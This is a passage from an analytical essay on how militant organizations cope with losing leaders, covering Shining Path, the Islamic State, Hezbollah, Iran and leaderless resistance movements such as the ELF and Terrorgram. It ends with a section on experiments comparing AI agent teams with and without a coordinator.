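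Its paperwork is part of the explanation. In Iraq, the group divided its territory into provinces with similar sets of departments, and it kept payrolls, expense reports and personnel files. Someone who took over a province after an arrest found the jobs already defined and a record of who held them. This system fits Whiteside's argument that the group attached authority to the office instead of the person. The files also made the group less secure, as Shapiro's tradeoff predicts, because American troops captured many of them.

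Other events helped at least as much. American troops left Iraq at the end of 2011, the civil war in Syria gave the group a refuge and recruits, and its raids on Iraqi prisons freed hundreds of experienced members. Good procedures kept the group in existence until conditions improved, but it probably could not have taken Mosul through good procedures alone.

The secrecy that helped the Islamic State survive weakened its leaders' public authority. A caliph claims the obedience of all Muslims, which is hard to do in secret. Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi made his claim on camera in a Mosul mosque in July 2014, but his successors did not show their faces. A spokesman announced each one in an audio recording, and fighters from Nigeria to Afghanistan then posed for photographs while swearing allegiance to a man they knew only by an alias. In 2020, the United States published interrogation reports from 2008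 in which one of these successors, Abu Ibrahim, had identified dozens of his comrades. Because he could not appear in public, he had few ways to respond.

The office still gives scattered branches a common name and a single person to pledge loyalty to. It is much less clear that its holder can inspire recruits or plan operations, and the branches do more of that work. In 2015, the group used its base in Syria to organize the attacks that killed 130 people in Paris. After the group lost that base, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, an attack American officials attributed to the branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

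The Islamic State suffered its largest loss, the ability to tax and govern millions of people, through a military campaign rather than decapitation. Kurdish-led forces with American air support took the caliphate's last village in March 2019, seven months before American troops cornered Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the group's best-known leader.

### Hezbollah

Hassan Nasrallah became leader of the Lebanese movement Hezbollah after Israel killed his predecessor, Abbas al-Musawi, in February 1992. The group chose Nasrallah, who was 31, within days, and over the next three decades he made it far stronger than it had been under Musawi. When a government kills a leader, the successor may be more capable.

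In September 2024, Israel attacked Hezbollah's lower ranks as well as its top leaders. Explosives hidden in pagers and walkie-talkies wounded thousands of people on September 17 and 18, and an air strike killed senior commanders of the group's elite force on September 20. Israel killed Nasrallah on September 27 and his expected successor, Hashem Safieddine, about a week later. Naim Qassem, the deputy leader for more than 30 years, took over on October 29.

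That was 32 days after Nasrallah's death, in the middle of a war. Local units kept fighting Israeli troops in southern Lebanon during the gap, so they could evidently manage without daily orders. But Hezbollah became less able to decide on a strategy and impose it on the enemy. Nasrallah had insisted that the group would fight until the war in Gaza ended. Under Qassem, it accepted a separate ceasefire in November 2024, and for the next 15 months it hardly responded to frequent Israeli strikes. The overthrow of the Syrian government in December 2024 also cut its main land route for Iranian weapons, a loss unrelated to the change of leader.

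On March 2, 2026, two days after the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Hezbollah attacked Israel. Israel replied with air strikes and a ground invasion that by late August had killed more than 4,300 people, according to Lebanese figures in Naharnet's *Qassem again rejects Lebanon-Israel deal, refuses 'surrender'* (2026). Israel has destroyed much of Hezbollah's arsenal in the wars since 2023, but *The Hizballah Predicament* (Elghossain and Wermenbol, 2026) points out that the group reorganized, rearmed and used new tactics and technology to kill Israeli officers. The paper describes an organization that fights, takes part in party politics, provides social services and smuggles goods. A strike on its military headquarters leaves in place most of the people who do the political, social and smuggling work.

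Hezbollah also had outside help. Elghossain and Wermenbol cite a Reuters report on how Iran's Revolutionary Guards got the group ready for war again after its losses. If a foreign army can supply planning and training while a group rebuilds its command, the group has a reserve center that its enemies cannot easily reach from the battlefield. Few underground organizations have one, so Hezbollah's recovery is a poor guide to how the others would fare after similar losses.

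Hezbollah's political power in Lebanon may have shrunk more than its ability to fight. In 2008, when the Lebanese government tried to shut down the group's private telephone network, its gunmen seized much of west Beirut within days. The present government has sought to disarm Hezbollah since taking office nearly two years ago. In June 2026, it signed a framework deal with Israel that calls for the group to disarm, but Qassem rejected the deal. On December 1, the government referred the case of 13 people accused of smuggling explosives for Hezbollah to the court for national security cases. Supporters protested for four days. *Hezbollah chief vows more protests against Lebanese government* (Bassam, Abouhassira and Alashray, 2026) reports that on December 5 Qassem announced a political campaign of further protests and other civil action. Demonstrators again blocked important roads that day.

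The group may lack the strength to repeat its actions of 2008, or it may have decided that fighting other Lebanese during a conflict with Israel would be foolish. Either way, it can still draw thousands of people, as it did at the ceremony on the second anniversary of Nasrallah's death. Naharnet's *Qassem says Israel unable to 'break the resistance'* (2026) reports that Qassem declared there that Israel had failed to end the group's existence. His claim is true, but Nasrallah would have set a much higher standard.

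### Iran

Iran is a state, so its case shows what happens when an organization has legal rules for replacing its leader and can follow them openly. On February 28, 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, its supreme leader since 1989, and several senior commanders. Under the constitution, an elected assembly of clerics chooses the successor. Khamenei was 86, so Iranian officials already had good reason to think about who would replace him. His son Mojtaba succeeded him on March 8.

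After Khamenei was killed, Iran's government institutions kept working and its armed forces kept fighting. In *Why Decapitation Doesn’t Necessarily Defeat a Regime* (2026), Majid Yeganeh explains this with an argument from political scientist Robert Pape. A modern war is too complex for anyone to direct in detail from the top, so even a highly centralized state has to let lower commanders make many of the decisions. During the Second World War, for example, Stalin's high command sent representatives to the front with authority to make decisions there, because it could not command well from the rear without timely information. On this view, Khamenei set the aims of the war but did not run it, so the people who were already running it could continue after his death.

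It is harder to say who now performs Ali Khamenei's own function, which was to have the last word when powerful institutions disagreed. The strike that killed him injured his son Mojtaba, who has not appeared in public since. Mojtaba has also avoided audio broadcasts and communicates through written messages and chosen deputies. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that he missed the main funeral ceremonies for his father in July and did not send a note. *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (Asharq Al-Awsat, July 2026) says that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures makes decisions.

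In December, well-informed observers still disagreed about who held power in Iran. CIA director John Ratcliffe said on December 5 that the Revolutionary Guards were "calling the shots" and suggested that they could remove the supreme leader if they wanted to. The same day, the Crisis Group analyst Hamidreza Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, argued that Mojtaba Khamenei was consolidating his power. Azizi's main evidence is that in August Khamenei chose Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Guards, to run the Supreme National Security Council. Rezaei has since placed other conservatives in posts that oversee energy, food and infrastructure. Stephen N R (2026), in *‘They are calling the shots’*, notes that Ratcliffe did not disclose the intelligence behind his claim and that these appointments could mean either that the Guards are taking over or that Khamenei is ruling through men he trusts.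 Iran had a new supreme leader after eight days, but nine months later outsiders still could not tell whether he or the Guards were in charge.

This uncertainty also hurts the attackers. Pascal (2026), in *Decapitation Strikes and the Problem of Strategic Prediction*, argues that intelligence analysts spend years learning how foreign leaders make decisions, and that much of this knowledge becomes useless when lesser-known people replace those leaders. Pascal also thinks the United States and Israel could have struck Iran from the air at will without killing its leaders. If so, the killings added little to the military damage and made it harder to predict how Iran would respond.

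They did not produce concessions either. On November 30, Rezaei said that the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, would stay closed until Washington accepted seven conditions. Yeganeh contrasts this with Venezuela, where Delcy Rodríguez replaced the captured president Nicolás Maduro and has put up only token resistance to American demands. The state survived the loss of its leader in both countries, but the successors judged the consequences of resistance differently. A desire for revenge may partly explain Iran's resistance. According to the South China Morning Post's *Assassinations unleashed under Trump haunt Iran war endgame* (2026), mourners at Khamenei's funeral called on their government to kill the American president.

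Iran's survival is weak evidence about clandestine groups, because they have to avoid the things that helped it most. A ministry can train several possible replacements for a minister and publish the new one's name, so every official can find out who is entitled to give orders. An underground cell that did the same would soon be caught. A state can also tax people and conscript soldiers whether or not they admire the leader, so it depends less on the charisma that Price thinks terrorist leaders must supply. Iran is more useful as an upper limit on how well such groups could cope with losing a leader. Even with a constitution and large armed forces, it replaced a person much faster than it settled who would do his work. Settling that would presumably be even harder for a secret organization.

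### What four chosen cases can prove

All four organizations still exist in some form, but they can't be used to estimate how often groups survive the loss of a leader. They are famous partly because they were large and lasted a long time. Historians seldom write detailed accounts of a sect of 40 people that dissolves when the police arrest its founder.

The Islamic State's history alone disproves the claim that no group can survive the repeated loss of its leader. The case of Shining Path in Peru makes it hard to argue that losing one man can't harm a large organization with a written doctrine and intact regional commands.

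The four organizations differ in so many ways that several explanations fit their outcomes equally well. Shining Path was the only one that never agreed on a successor, and its violence fell furthest, as Price's theory would predict. But it was also the only one whose leader lived to call for peace, and its members could accept an amnesty. Israel attacked Hezbollah's communications, weapons and middle ranks in the same weeks as its leader.

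The decisive weakness is also much easier to find once the result is known. *The Sendero File* drew on close knowledge of Shining Path and examined the features that researchers still consider important. It predicted a struggle for power but still expected the organization to withstand the loss of Guzmán. Any judgment of Iran or Hezbollah in December 2026 could go wrong in the same way. News of Shining Path's split came 16 months after Guzmán's capture, and Mojtaba Khamenei has been supreme leader for only nine months.

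## Leaderless resistance: the doctrine and its record

Shining Path, the Islamic State, Hezbollah and Iran all had leaders who could be removed. Leaderless resistance is meant to avoid that weakness, and white supremacists, environmental saboteurs and jihadists have all tried some version of it.

### From Amoss to Beam

The phrase "leaderless resistance" comes from Ulius Amoss, an anti-communist American who served in the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime forerunner of the CIA, and founded a private intelligence service in 1946. According to Beam (1992), in *Leaderless Resistance*, Amoss was preparing for a communist takeover of the United States. Joosse (2014), in *Leaderless Resistance, Radical Environmentalism, and Asymmetrical Warfare*, instead connects the idea with Amoss's work against communist influence in Eastern Europe.

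The date is uncertain too. Beam writes that Amoss first wrote about leaderless resistance on April 17, 1962, but the University of Oregon Libraries' *Ulius L. Amoss papers*, a guide to his archive, dates his death to November 9, 1961. Beam may have seen something that Amoss's organization printed after he died, or he may have been wrong. Garfinkel dates Amoss's fear of a takeover only to the early 1960s. The historian Jeffrey Kaplan's *'Leaderless Resistance'* (1997) traces the practice to the early 1970s and the National Socialist Liberation Front, a neo-Nazi group led by Joseph Tommasi, but credits Beam with the first comprehensive definition.

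Louis Beam belonged to the Ku Klux Klan. He published his essay on leaderless resistance in his own newsletter in 1983 and again in a journal in 1992. Between the two publications, he stood trial for sedition. The 1992 version carries a note that he wrote it in 1983, but it mentions events of late 1991, so he must have revised it. Gruen (2010), in *Leadership vs. Leaderless Resistance*, reports that the idea became popular on the far right after an October 1992 meeting in Estes Park, Colorado, where Beam spoke and the organizer included his essay in the published proceedings.

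### Beam's argument

Beam first argues that an infiltrator in a hierarchy, which he calls a pyramid, can betray everyone below his own level and often some people above it. Electronic surveillance can also reveal the chain of command from outside. He concludes that a hierarchy endangers its members whenever the state is able and willing to penetrate it.

The usual remedy is to divide the organization into cells. Beam accepts that this worked for communists in the United States, and claims that the authorities found only one of at least six secret cells in the wartime government. But those cells took money and direction from a headquarters backed by a foreign state. The American far right had neither, so Beam rules this option out for lack of resources. He doesn't argue that a hidden command is unsafe.

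That leaves cells with no command. Beam expects them to act in similar ways because their members share an outlook, follow the same news and respond to the same events. "No one need issue an order to anyone," he writes. He expects some to act when they think the time is right and others to follow their example. If there are a thousand such cells, the government cannot destroy much of the movement by penetrating one. Beam adds that isolation will weed out people who join groups for company or to play at rebellion.

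Beam's historical example is the committees of correspondence, through which American colonists organized against British rule. It is a poor example because the committees wrote to each other and, by Beam's own account, passed information from colony to colony. They are evidence that groups can cooperate without a commander, but not that they can do so without contact. The colonists also created a congress and an army with a commander in chief before they won.

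Beam concedes that critics could say a good deal against his proposal and calls it "a child of necessity". This description fits a survey of American white power activists cited by Joosse, in which those who favored leaderless resistance tended to be more afraid of infiltration but did not have a stronger preference for violence.

### Whether small cells keep informers out

Beam was largely right about the risks of a hierarchy. Gruen describes how the best-known white separatist organizations in the United States broke up after their leaders died or went to prison. Guards at the Aryan Nations' 20-acre compound in Idaho shot at a passing woman, ran her car off the road and assaulted her and her son. She won $6.3 million in court, and the group had to close the compound. A scattered movement has no such property to lose. Groups that organized later did no better. Scott Stewart, a former State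 Department security agent, writes in ASIS International's *Leaderless Resistance* that the authorities quickly infiltrated the neo-Nazi groups Atomwaffen and The Base, as well as the people who plotted to kidnap the governor of Michigan.

But small cells do not keep informers out. Alex Curtis, a white supremacist in San Diego, argued that public propagandists and secret attackers should be strictly separate, but he did both. He published a magazine and ran a telephone hotline while he and four associates vandalized synagogues and harassed local officials. According to Gruen, one informant with a criminal case pending gave evidence against Curtis, and another made friends with a member of the cell. The police learned enough to get a wiretap, and prosecutors charged Curtis in November 2000. Members of a cell know as much about each other as members of any small group, so leaderless resistance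 can limit how far a betrayal spreads but cannot prevent one.

A person who works entirely alone has no accomplice who could inform on him. Eric Rudolph bombed the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta, at least two abortion clinics and a gay bar, then evaded the FBI for five years in the woods of North Carolina, where he at times ate acorns and salamanders. A rookie police officer caught him searching a dumpster for food in 2003. Rudolph stayed free for a long time because he was isolated, but he spent that time trying to survive.

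### The Earth Liberation Front

Radical environmentalists came closest to fully testing the doctrine. The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) had no membership and was a name that people used when they burned ski resorts, car dealerships, laboratories and forestry offices. Anyone could act in its name by following three rules, which Garfinkel took from its website. They had to cause financial losses to people who profited from destroying nature, educate the public, and take every precaution against harming people or animals. Garfinkel quotes an FBI estimate that the ELF and the similar Animal Liberation Front (ALF) had committed about 600 crimes in the United States since 1996, causing more than $42 million in damage.

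A group that called itself the Family set many of the largest fires. The Seattle Times' *An activist-turned-informant* (2006) describes how investigators found it. For years they had made no progress, partly because fire destroys evidence. In March 2001, someone burned 35 vehicles at a Chevrolet dealership in Eugene, Oregon. Shortly afterward, a woman reported a stolen vehicle, told the police that she suspected Jacob Ferguson, a local guitarist they had never heard of, and then withdrew the report. A few days later, another woman came to the police station to ask about both the report and the fire.

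They found no evidence that he had burned the cars, and it remains unclear whether he was involved. But a grand jury questioned his friends, and by September 2004 he was cooperating. He admitted taking part in at least four other arsons and traveled around the country secretly recording at least six alleged accomplices. The arrests began in December 2005, and one of the suspects, Kevin Tubbs, then agreed to cooperate too. By May 2006, prosecutors had accused 13 people of 17 attacks between 1996 and 2001. The group was eventually accused of 20 arsons, and ten members received sentences of three to 13 years in 2007, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremists (SPLC, 2012).

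Ferguson could expose so many people because several members of the Family had known each other since a long anti-logging protest in 1995 and 1996, and they joined different attacks in different combinations. The Family was not much like the phantom cells Beam had imagined. In the earlier example of 12 people in separate cells of three, a prisoner could name only two others.

The links that exposed the Family probably also made it effective. EBSCO's *Operation Backfire*, an encyclopedia article on the investigation, puts the damage the Family caused at about $48 million. That figure is hard to reconcile with the FBI's estimate of more than $42 million for both movements, but together they suggest that one group did much of the damage with about 3% of the crimes. If Joosse is right that the ELF caused well over $100 million in damage, the Family's share was less than half, still a large share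 for some 20 attacks.

Beam's prediction that the loss of one cell would leave the others untouched held up. Ferguson could not have led the police to the Long Island teenagers who set fires after apparently reading about the ELF in the news and on its website, because he had presumably never heard of them. The ELF still declined, and Counter Extremism Project's *Earth Liberation Front* describes it as less active than in the 1990s and early 2000s. The arrests cannot fully explain the decline, because attacks in the Pacific Northwest had become rarer before Ferguson began to talk. Garfinkel warned in 2003 that harsh sentences might attract recruits, citing a young activist who received more than 22 years for burning three vehicles. The later decline is some evidence against that fear, though nobody knows how many attacks there would have been with lighter sentences.

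### Whether a shared cause can replace orders

The ELF's shared cause worked better in one respect than Beam had promised. Joosse (2007) argues in *Leaderless Resistance and Ideological Inclusion* that quarrels over ideology had weakened older radical groups such as Earth First!. The ELF dropped every question except how to stop the destruction of nature. An anarchist and someone who disliked anarchists could both burn a logging office in its name without agreeing on anything else, and Joosse thinks this produced more attacks. This advantage comes from holding no meetings at which members could split over a resolution, not from secrecy.

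On the far right, the outlook that Beam took for granted has become less common. *Ideological Leaderless Resistance in the Digital Age* (Ware, 2022) describes attackers who pick their beliefs from many extremist sources online. A teenager who killed two people at a gay bar in Bratislava in October 2022 had named Jews as his main enemy in his manifesto. Ware expects such attackers to cause more violence and chaos but achieve no lasting strategic success. The ELF also took in people with different beliefs, but its rules directed them toward a fairly narrow set of targets. Attacks by people who agree on neither beliefs nor targets are unlikely to form a campaign.

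Garfinkel compares the ELF with Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), an English campaign founded in 1999 to close the animal-testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences. SHAC's supporters harassed the company's investors, banks and insurers until most of them cut ties with it. The British government had to provide the company with a bank account in 2001 and insurance in 2002. SHAC achieved more of what it wanted than any other movement in Garfinkel's study, though the company survived.

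SHAC described itself as a campaign without official members and denied organizing illegal acts. Garfinkel concludes that it was really a clandestine organization, because somebody obtained and distributed confidential documents, somebody controlled the websites, and somebody told mailing-list subscribers (5,000 in Britain) when and where to protest. If so, SHAC's success is evidence that coordination works, and its loose structure was mostly a legal defense.

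### How often the far right practiced what it preached

Far-right writers discussed leaderless resistance much more than their followers practiced it. George Michael, a political scientist cited by Gruen, calls it largely a construct of scholars and journalists, who use it to attribute sporadic violence to a larger plan. Michael nevertheless lists 16 cases that fit the description. One is that of Joseph Christopher, who killed at least 13 people in 1980, three years before Beam's essay appeared, so fitting the description does not show that an attacker was following the doctrine.

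*Leaderless Resistance and the Truly Leaderless*, a study of the manifesto of the Phineas Priesthood, similarly distinguishes people who adopt a movement's leaderless doctrine from those who develop their own ideology outside any movement. A count of lone attackers that includes both groups makes the doctrine look more influential than it was. It isn't even clear that Timothy McVeigh, the most famous supposed example, had read Beam. Joosse notes that McVeigh seems to have drawn his inspiration mainly from novels.

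Many leaders on the far right rejected the doctrine. William Pierce, who led the National Alliance, was its most prominent opponent. Tim Bishop of the Aryan Nations said his mail from prisoners proved it didn't work, because 50 people would go 50 different ways and many would end up in prison. Others adopted it when they had little choice. August Kreis, who led a faction of the Aryan Nations with perhaps a dozen followers, announced in 2007 that the faction would become leaderless, though its website went on asking for contributions. Kreis had already lost his organization and could use the doctrine to present this as his own decision.

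### Sageman against Hoffman

A better-known dispute concerns al-Qaeda. In his 2008 book *Leaderless Jihad*, the terrorism researcher Marc Sageman argued that the main threat no longer came from bin Laden's organization. In Joosse's summary, Sageman divides al-Qaeda's followers into three waves. The first wave was made up of men who had gone to Afghanistan to fight the Soviet army in the 1980s. The second joined bin Laden in the 1990s, and he trained and directed them. The third, after 2001, consisted of local groups that imitated al-Qaeda without joining it. Al-Qaeda's leaders could not select these people and could give them only vague directions through the mass media, where the police could hear them too.

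Sageman thought that a movement of this kind would limit itself. Anyone could claim to fight for al-Qaeda, including people with no ability, and their attacks did not amount to a strategy. He mainly feared that governments would overreact and drive new recruits to the movement just as it was dying out.

Bruce Hoffman, another leading scholar of terrorism, replied in *Foreign Affairs* that Sageman had mistaken part of the threat for all of it and had written off an organization that still existed. Sageman answered that Hoffman had misrepresented him.

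Documents from the house in Pakistan where American forces killed bin Laden in 2011 partly support each of them. In his letters, bin Laden advised a branch in North Africa on handling money, asked for the résumé of the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki, and refused to let the Somali group al-Shabaab use al-Qaeda's name. He still had an organization, as Hoffman said. But although he could refuse to recognize a group, he could not prevent strangers from killing people in al-Qaeda's name. He worried that others had damaged the name and even considered changing it. His associates disagreed about whether to disown or bring in groups that acted without consulting them.

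Nidal Hasan, an American army officer, did roughly that at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. He had written to Awlaki and received very little in reply. Hoffman had once defined terrorism as the work of an organization with a chain of command, but after Fort Hood he described encouraging individuals outside any such chain as a new al-Qaeda strategy.

The disagreement depends partly on whether one counts attacks or looks at the worst ones. Stewart writes in the ASIS International article that lone attackers or small cells have carried out nearly every successful terrorist attack in the United States since 2001, which supports Sageman's view. Hoffman's view is supported by the 2015 Paris attack, which the Islamic State organized centrally.

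### How deadly lone attackers are

Lone attackers vary enormously in how many people they kill. The table lists five attacks by far-right individuals and two by Islamic State teams.

| Attack | Attackers | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| Mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand | One man | 51 |
| Two schools in Aracruz, Brazil | One | 4 |
| A store in Jacksonville, Florida | One man | 3 |
| A gay bar in Bratislava, Slovakia | One man | 2 |
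| Outside a mosque in Eskişehir, Turkey | One man | 0 (5 wounded) |
| Paris, 2015 | Team | 130 |
| A concert hall near Moscow, 2024 | Team | More than 140 |

The five lone attackers killed 60 people, 51 of them in Christchurch. The average was 12 and the median was three. Both teams killed more than twice as many people as the deadliest individual. These are famous cases, though, and ordinary group attacks are much smaller. In the data Hepworth used to study retaliation, al-Qaida and its allies killed three to four people per attack. Typical lone and group attacks may therefore kill similar numbers of people, but the very largest attacks usually need a team.

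Any American average also depends strongly on whether researchers classify the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, as the work of an individual or of a small cell. McVeigh set off the bomb alone, but an accomplice helped him prepare it.

Comparisons of completed attacks also leave out the plots that police stopped. If police prevented nine out of ten group plots and half of lone plots, and a completed group attack killed 20 people while a lone attack killed three, group plots would kill an average of two people each and lone plots 1.5. Individuals could still carry out most completed attacks, as Stewart reports for the United States, even though group plots were slightly deadlier on average.

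### What a movement gives up

Without an organization, an attacker has to raise the money, make the plan and learn the skills alone. Stewart thinks this lack of training and resources is the main weakness of leaderless attackers. Many ask strangers for help with weapons or bombs and find that they are talking to an undercover agent. Stewart cites failed plots in Wichita, Oklahoma City and Pittsburgh between 2013 and 2019. Leaderless resistance can therefore lead incompetent attackers to the informers it is meant to protect them from. Isolation also fails to filter out people who aren't serious, contrary to what Beam expected, because nobody is in a position to turn them away.

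A leaderless movement also has trouble timing its attacks. Defense One's *The Strategy of Violent White Supremacy Is Evolving* (2019) discusses the massacre at a store in El Paso, Texas, that August. White nationalists were getting more of what they wanted from ordinary politics than they had in years, but the killings led to calls for a crackdown on them. A leader could have seen this and told followers to wait. McVeigh misjudged the public in the same way when he hoped his bomb would start a revolution.

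The record on restraint is more mixed. Abrahms and his co-authors found that groups with weak leadership tend to attack civilians more often, but the ELF was a partial exception. By 2003, there was no recorded case of an action it had claimed hurting or killing anyone. Garfinkel points out that this may make the movement look more restrained than it was, since nobody would have claimed a fire that killed someone. Still, its followers mostly destroyed property, and its rules told them to avoid injuries. A rule can apparently restrain people without a commander as long as they accept it, but nobody can punish or expel those who don't.

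The hardest thing for a leaderless movement to replace is a leader's ability to call off the violence. Abimael Guzmán could appeal for peace from his cell and take part of Shining Path with him. Kevin Tubbs, facing life in prison for his part in the Family's fires, wrote to a judge in January 2006 that such attacks did more harm than good. He may have meant it, but he had no authority over anyone else who used the ELF's name. Even if the movement achieved all its aims, nobody could declare the campaign over. Garfinkel argues that a government cannot negotiate with an ideology, and that a leaderless movement is unlikely to become more moderate with time. In an ordinary organization, people who turn against violence can argue for a change of policy, and the organization has property and a future to protect. In a leaderless movement they leave, while their old writings and deeds continue to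 attract recruits.

### How a center returns

Beam's cells were supposed to take their cues from newspapers, leaflets and computers, so somebody had to write what they read. Garfinkel attributes the ELF's success mostly to its press officers, who received anonymous messages from arsonists, passed them to journalists and maintained a website, but denied knowing who had set the fires. Garfinkel suspects that Beam wanted a similar role, as an author who inspires violence and names the enemy but takes no part in any crime.

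Gray (2013), in *Leaderless Resistance, Networked Organization, and Ideological Hegemony*, explains why such people become powerful. The sociologist Robert Michels had argued that a few members end up controlling every organization, usually because they control its resources. A leaderless movement has few resources to control, but some people have a much larger audience than others, which makes them hubs in the network even though they command no one. Gray argues that they decide which ideas, targets and people the movement admires, and that they hold back potential rivals.

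Their influence has limits. Joosse examined 62 *New York Times* articles about the ELF and found that its spokespeople had difficulty getting their message across, partly because they had to explain the motives of people they claimed not to know.

Lone attackers rely on what others write. Joosse cites a study of 119 of them in which 68% had read literature from a wider movement and 59% had written letters or made public statements explaining their beliefs. Later attackers read some of those statements, and the Bratislava gunman mentioned his predecessors by name.

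### What followed the Terrorgram arrests

The same gunman's case shows how a center can escape notice. Two weeks after the attack, Ware described him as having acted alone after picking up his ideas on the internet. But according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, he had spent three years in Terrorgram, a network of neo-Nazi channels on the messaging app Telegram. ADL's *The Terrorgram Collective* explains that an inner circle of propagandists, the Collective, gave this audience publications that praised mass killers as "saints" and contained instructions for further attacks. ProPublica and the television program FRONTLINE linked 35 crimes to Terrorgram, including shootings, stabbings and bomb plots.

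American police arrested two of the Collective's leaders, Dallas Humber and Matthew Allison, in September 2024. The Justice Department's *Leader of Transnational Terrorist Group Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison* says that Humber and others gave attackers technical and operational guidance as well as inspiration, and it lists the Bratislava shooting among the results. Prosecutors have an interest in making a network look organized, but their account fits the gunman's long involvement. Although he had no commander in the usual sense, he depended on a small group of people whom the police could find and arrest.

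The State Department designated the Terrorgram Collective and three of its leaders, in Brazil, Croatia and South Africa, as terrorists in January 2025. Humber was sentenced to 30 years in prison that December. In March 2026, a Canadian court sentenced Matthew Althorpe to 20 years for producing propaganda for Terrorgram and Atomwaffen (Public Prosecution Service of Canada, *Althorpe Sentenced for Terrorism*, 2026).

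ISD's *Dismantling digital terror* (2025) concludes that the arrests had effectively dissolved the network by late 2024, but that it continued to inspire violence. People involved in the Collective urged others to leave Telegram because it was no longer safe. ProPublica found a closely allied group warning its followers about an undercover FBI agent, using information the group said Humber had supplied after her arrest. Raw Story's *‘Ruthless neo-Nazi terrorist’ grooms new attackers from inside jail* (2025) reports the government's claim that she was still coordinating with members by letter, telephone and video call more than a year later.

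A replacement for the shared channels appeared in less than a year, when a web forum called FashFront opened in mid-2025. It presented itself as the heir to older neo-Nazi forums, including Iron March, which had closed in 2017 according to Global Project Against Hate and Extremism's *New Neo-Nazi Web Forum “Fash Front” Reinvigorating Violent Accelerationist Movement*. Some early members called Terrorgram unproductive and advised against repeating its mistakes. But ADL found that as the forum grew, many members shared and revered the Collective's publications, which remain usable without an editor. The new forum doesn't prove that the movement is as dangerous as before, since publications and a place to discuss them cannot fully replace people who encourage a particular attacker and answer his questions.

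Defense One's article cites earlier studies in which repeated expulsions from online platforms weakened extremist communities without eliminating them. The history of The Base suggests that such weakening may be temporary. According to *The Resurgence of The Base in Europe* (Mrozowska, 2026), the group declined after arrests between 2019 and 2021 and became active again from 2023. In December 2025, Spanish police broke up a cell linked to it.

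## Experiments with AI agent teams that have or lack a coordinator

Researchers can test how structure affects AI agents by giving one model one set of tasks, changing only how the agents are organized, and comparing the scores. Usually the agents work alone, talk to each other as equals, or report to a coordinator that divides up the work and assembles the answer. Because almost everything else stays the same, a difference in scores is much better evidence about structure than a comparison of Hezbollah with the Earth Liberation Front, whose history nobody can rerun with a commander added.

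### Equals and coordinated teams on the same tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave every structure the same tools and computing budget. In independent teams, agents never communicated, and a final step simply joined their answers. In teams of equals, agents exchanged findings in rounds of debate. In coordinated teams, workers communicated only with the coordinator, while a hybrid design added some direct links between workers. The baseline was a single agent with the whole budget.

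The table shows average success rates on five of the six kinds of task.

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Equals | Coordinated team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Workplace tasks | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |

Teams of equals did better than coordinated teams at workplace tasks, web research and planning, and slightly worse at the other two tasks in the table. None of these gaps exceeds five percentage points. Communication made a bigger difference than having a coordinator, since independent teams, whose agents don't communicate, did worse than both other kinds of team at every task.

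Financial analysis suits a coordinator because it splits into parts, such as company filings and regulatory news, that different agents can research at the same time. Making an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished. Coordinated teams turned those steps into separate jobs and used up their budget on messages about them.

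Kim and colleagues also estimated that errors multiplied 17.2 times in independent teams, 7.8 times among equals and 4.4 times under a coordinator. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of failed tasks. A single agent already failed about half of the tasks, and the teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many. The extra work also had no significant effect on performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams. A coordinator does seem to catch some mistakes, though its advantage over equals is modest. Agents overlooked facts established earlier at a rate of 8% with a coordinator, 11% among equals and 24% in independent teams.

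### What it costs to work without a coordinator

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams of equals took 26 turns per task on average, compared with 28 for teams with a coordinator and seven for a single agent. The number of turns grew roughly with the 1.7th power of team size, so doubling a team more than tripled the number of turns. A large population in which everyone talks to everyone would soon use most of its budget on talking, with or without a leader.

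In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), agents editing the same program without a leader wrote to the same function at the same time 11.5 times per trial, compared with 8.5 times under a leader. They also sent 11% more messages and 21% more text. When agents instead worked from an explicit map of the tasks and their dependencies, these collisions fell to one per trial, and the agents sent about a third fewer messages than teams with a leader. The leader apparently helped largely by keeping track of who was doing what, which a shared record can also do. But the record is then a center too, and deleting it would presumably bring the collisions back.

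Giving an agent the title of coordinator may have no effect. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) describes coding teams in which one agent was told it was the coordinator and the others weren't told. The researchers had predicted that a coordinator would help when two agents held conflicting rules and somebody had to arbitrate. With four agents, teams with a coordinator succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and teams without one in 12 of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then moved the grading files out of the agents' reach and repeated the experiment with eight agents, and the two kinds of team did equally well.

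A fixed order of work can also replace a coordinator. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, gave teams of 16 agents complicated business and technical tasks. When a coordinator assigned the roles, teams running Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.767 out of 1. When the agents took turns, each reading the finished work of those before it and choosing its own role, they scored 0.875. Two open-weight models showed similar gains.

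In a smaller trial, however, agents that chose their roles at the same time scored 0.503, below the 0.640 of a coordinated team, because several picked the same job. So agents could do without a coordinator if they could see what the others had already done, though they still depended on Dochkina to set the order. The exact size of the gap means little because other language models graded the work and the tasks were artificial.

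### Faulty agents and lost messages

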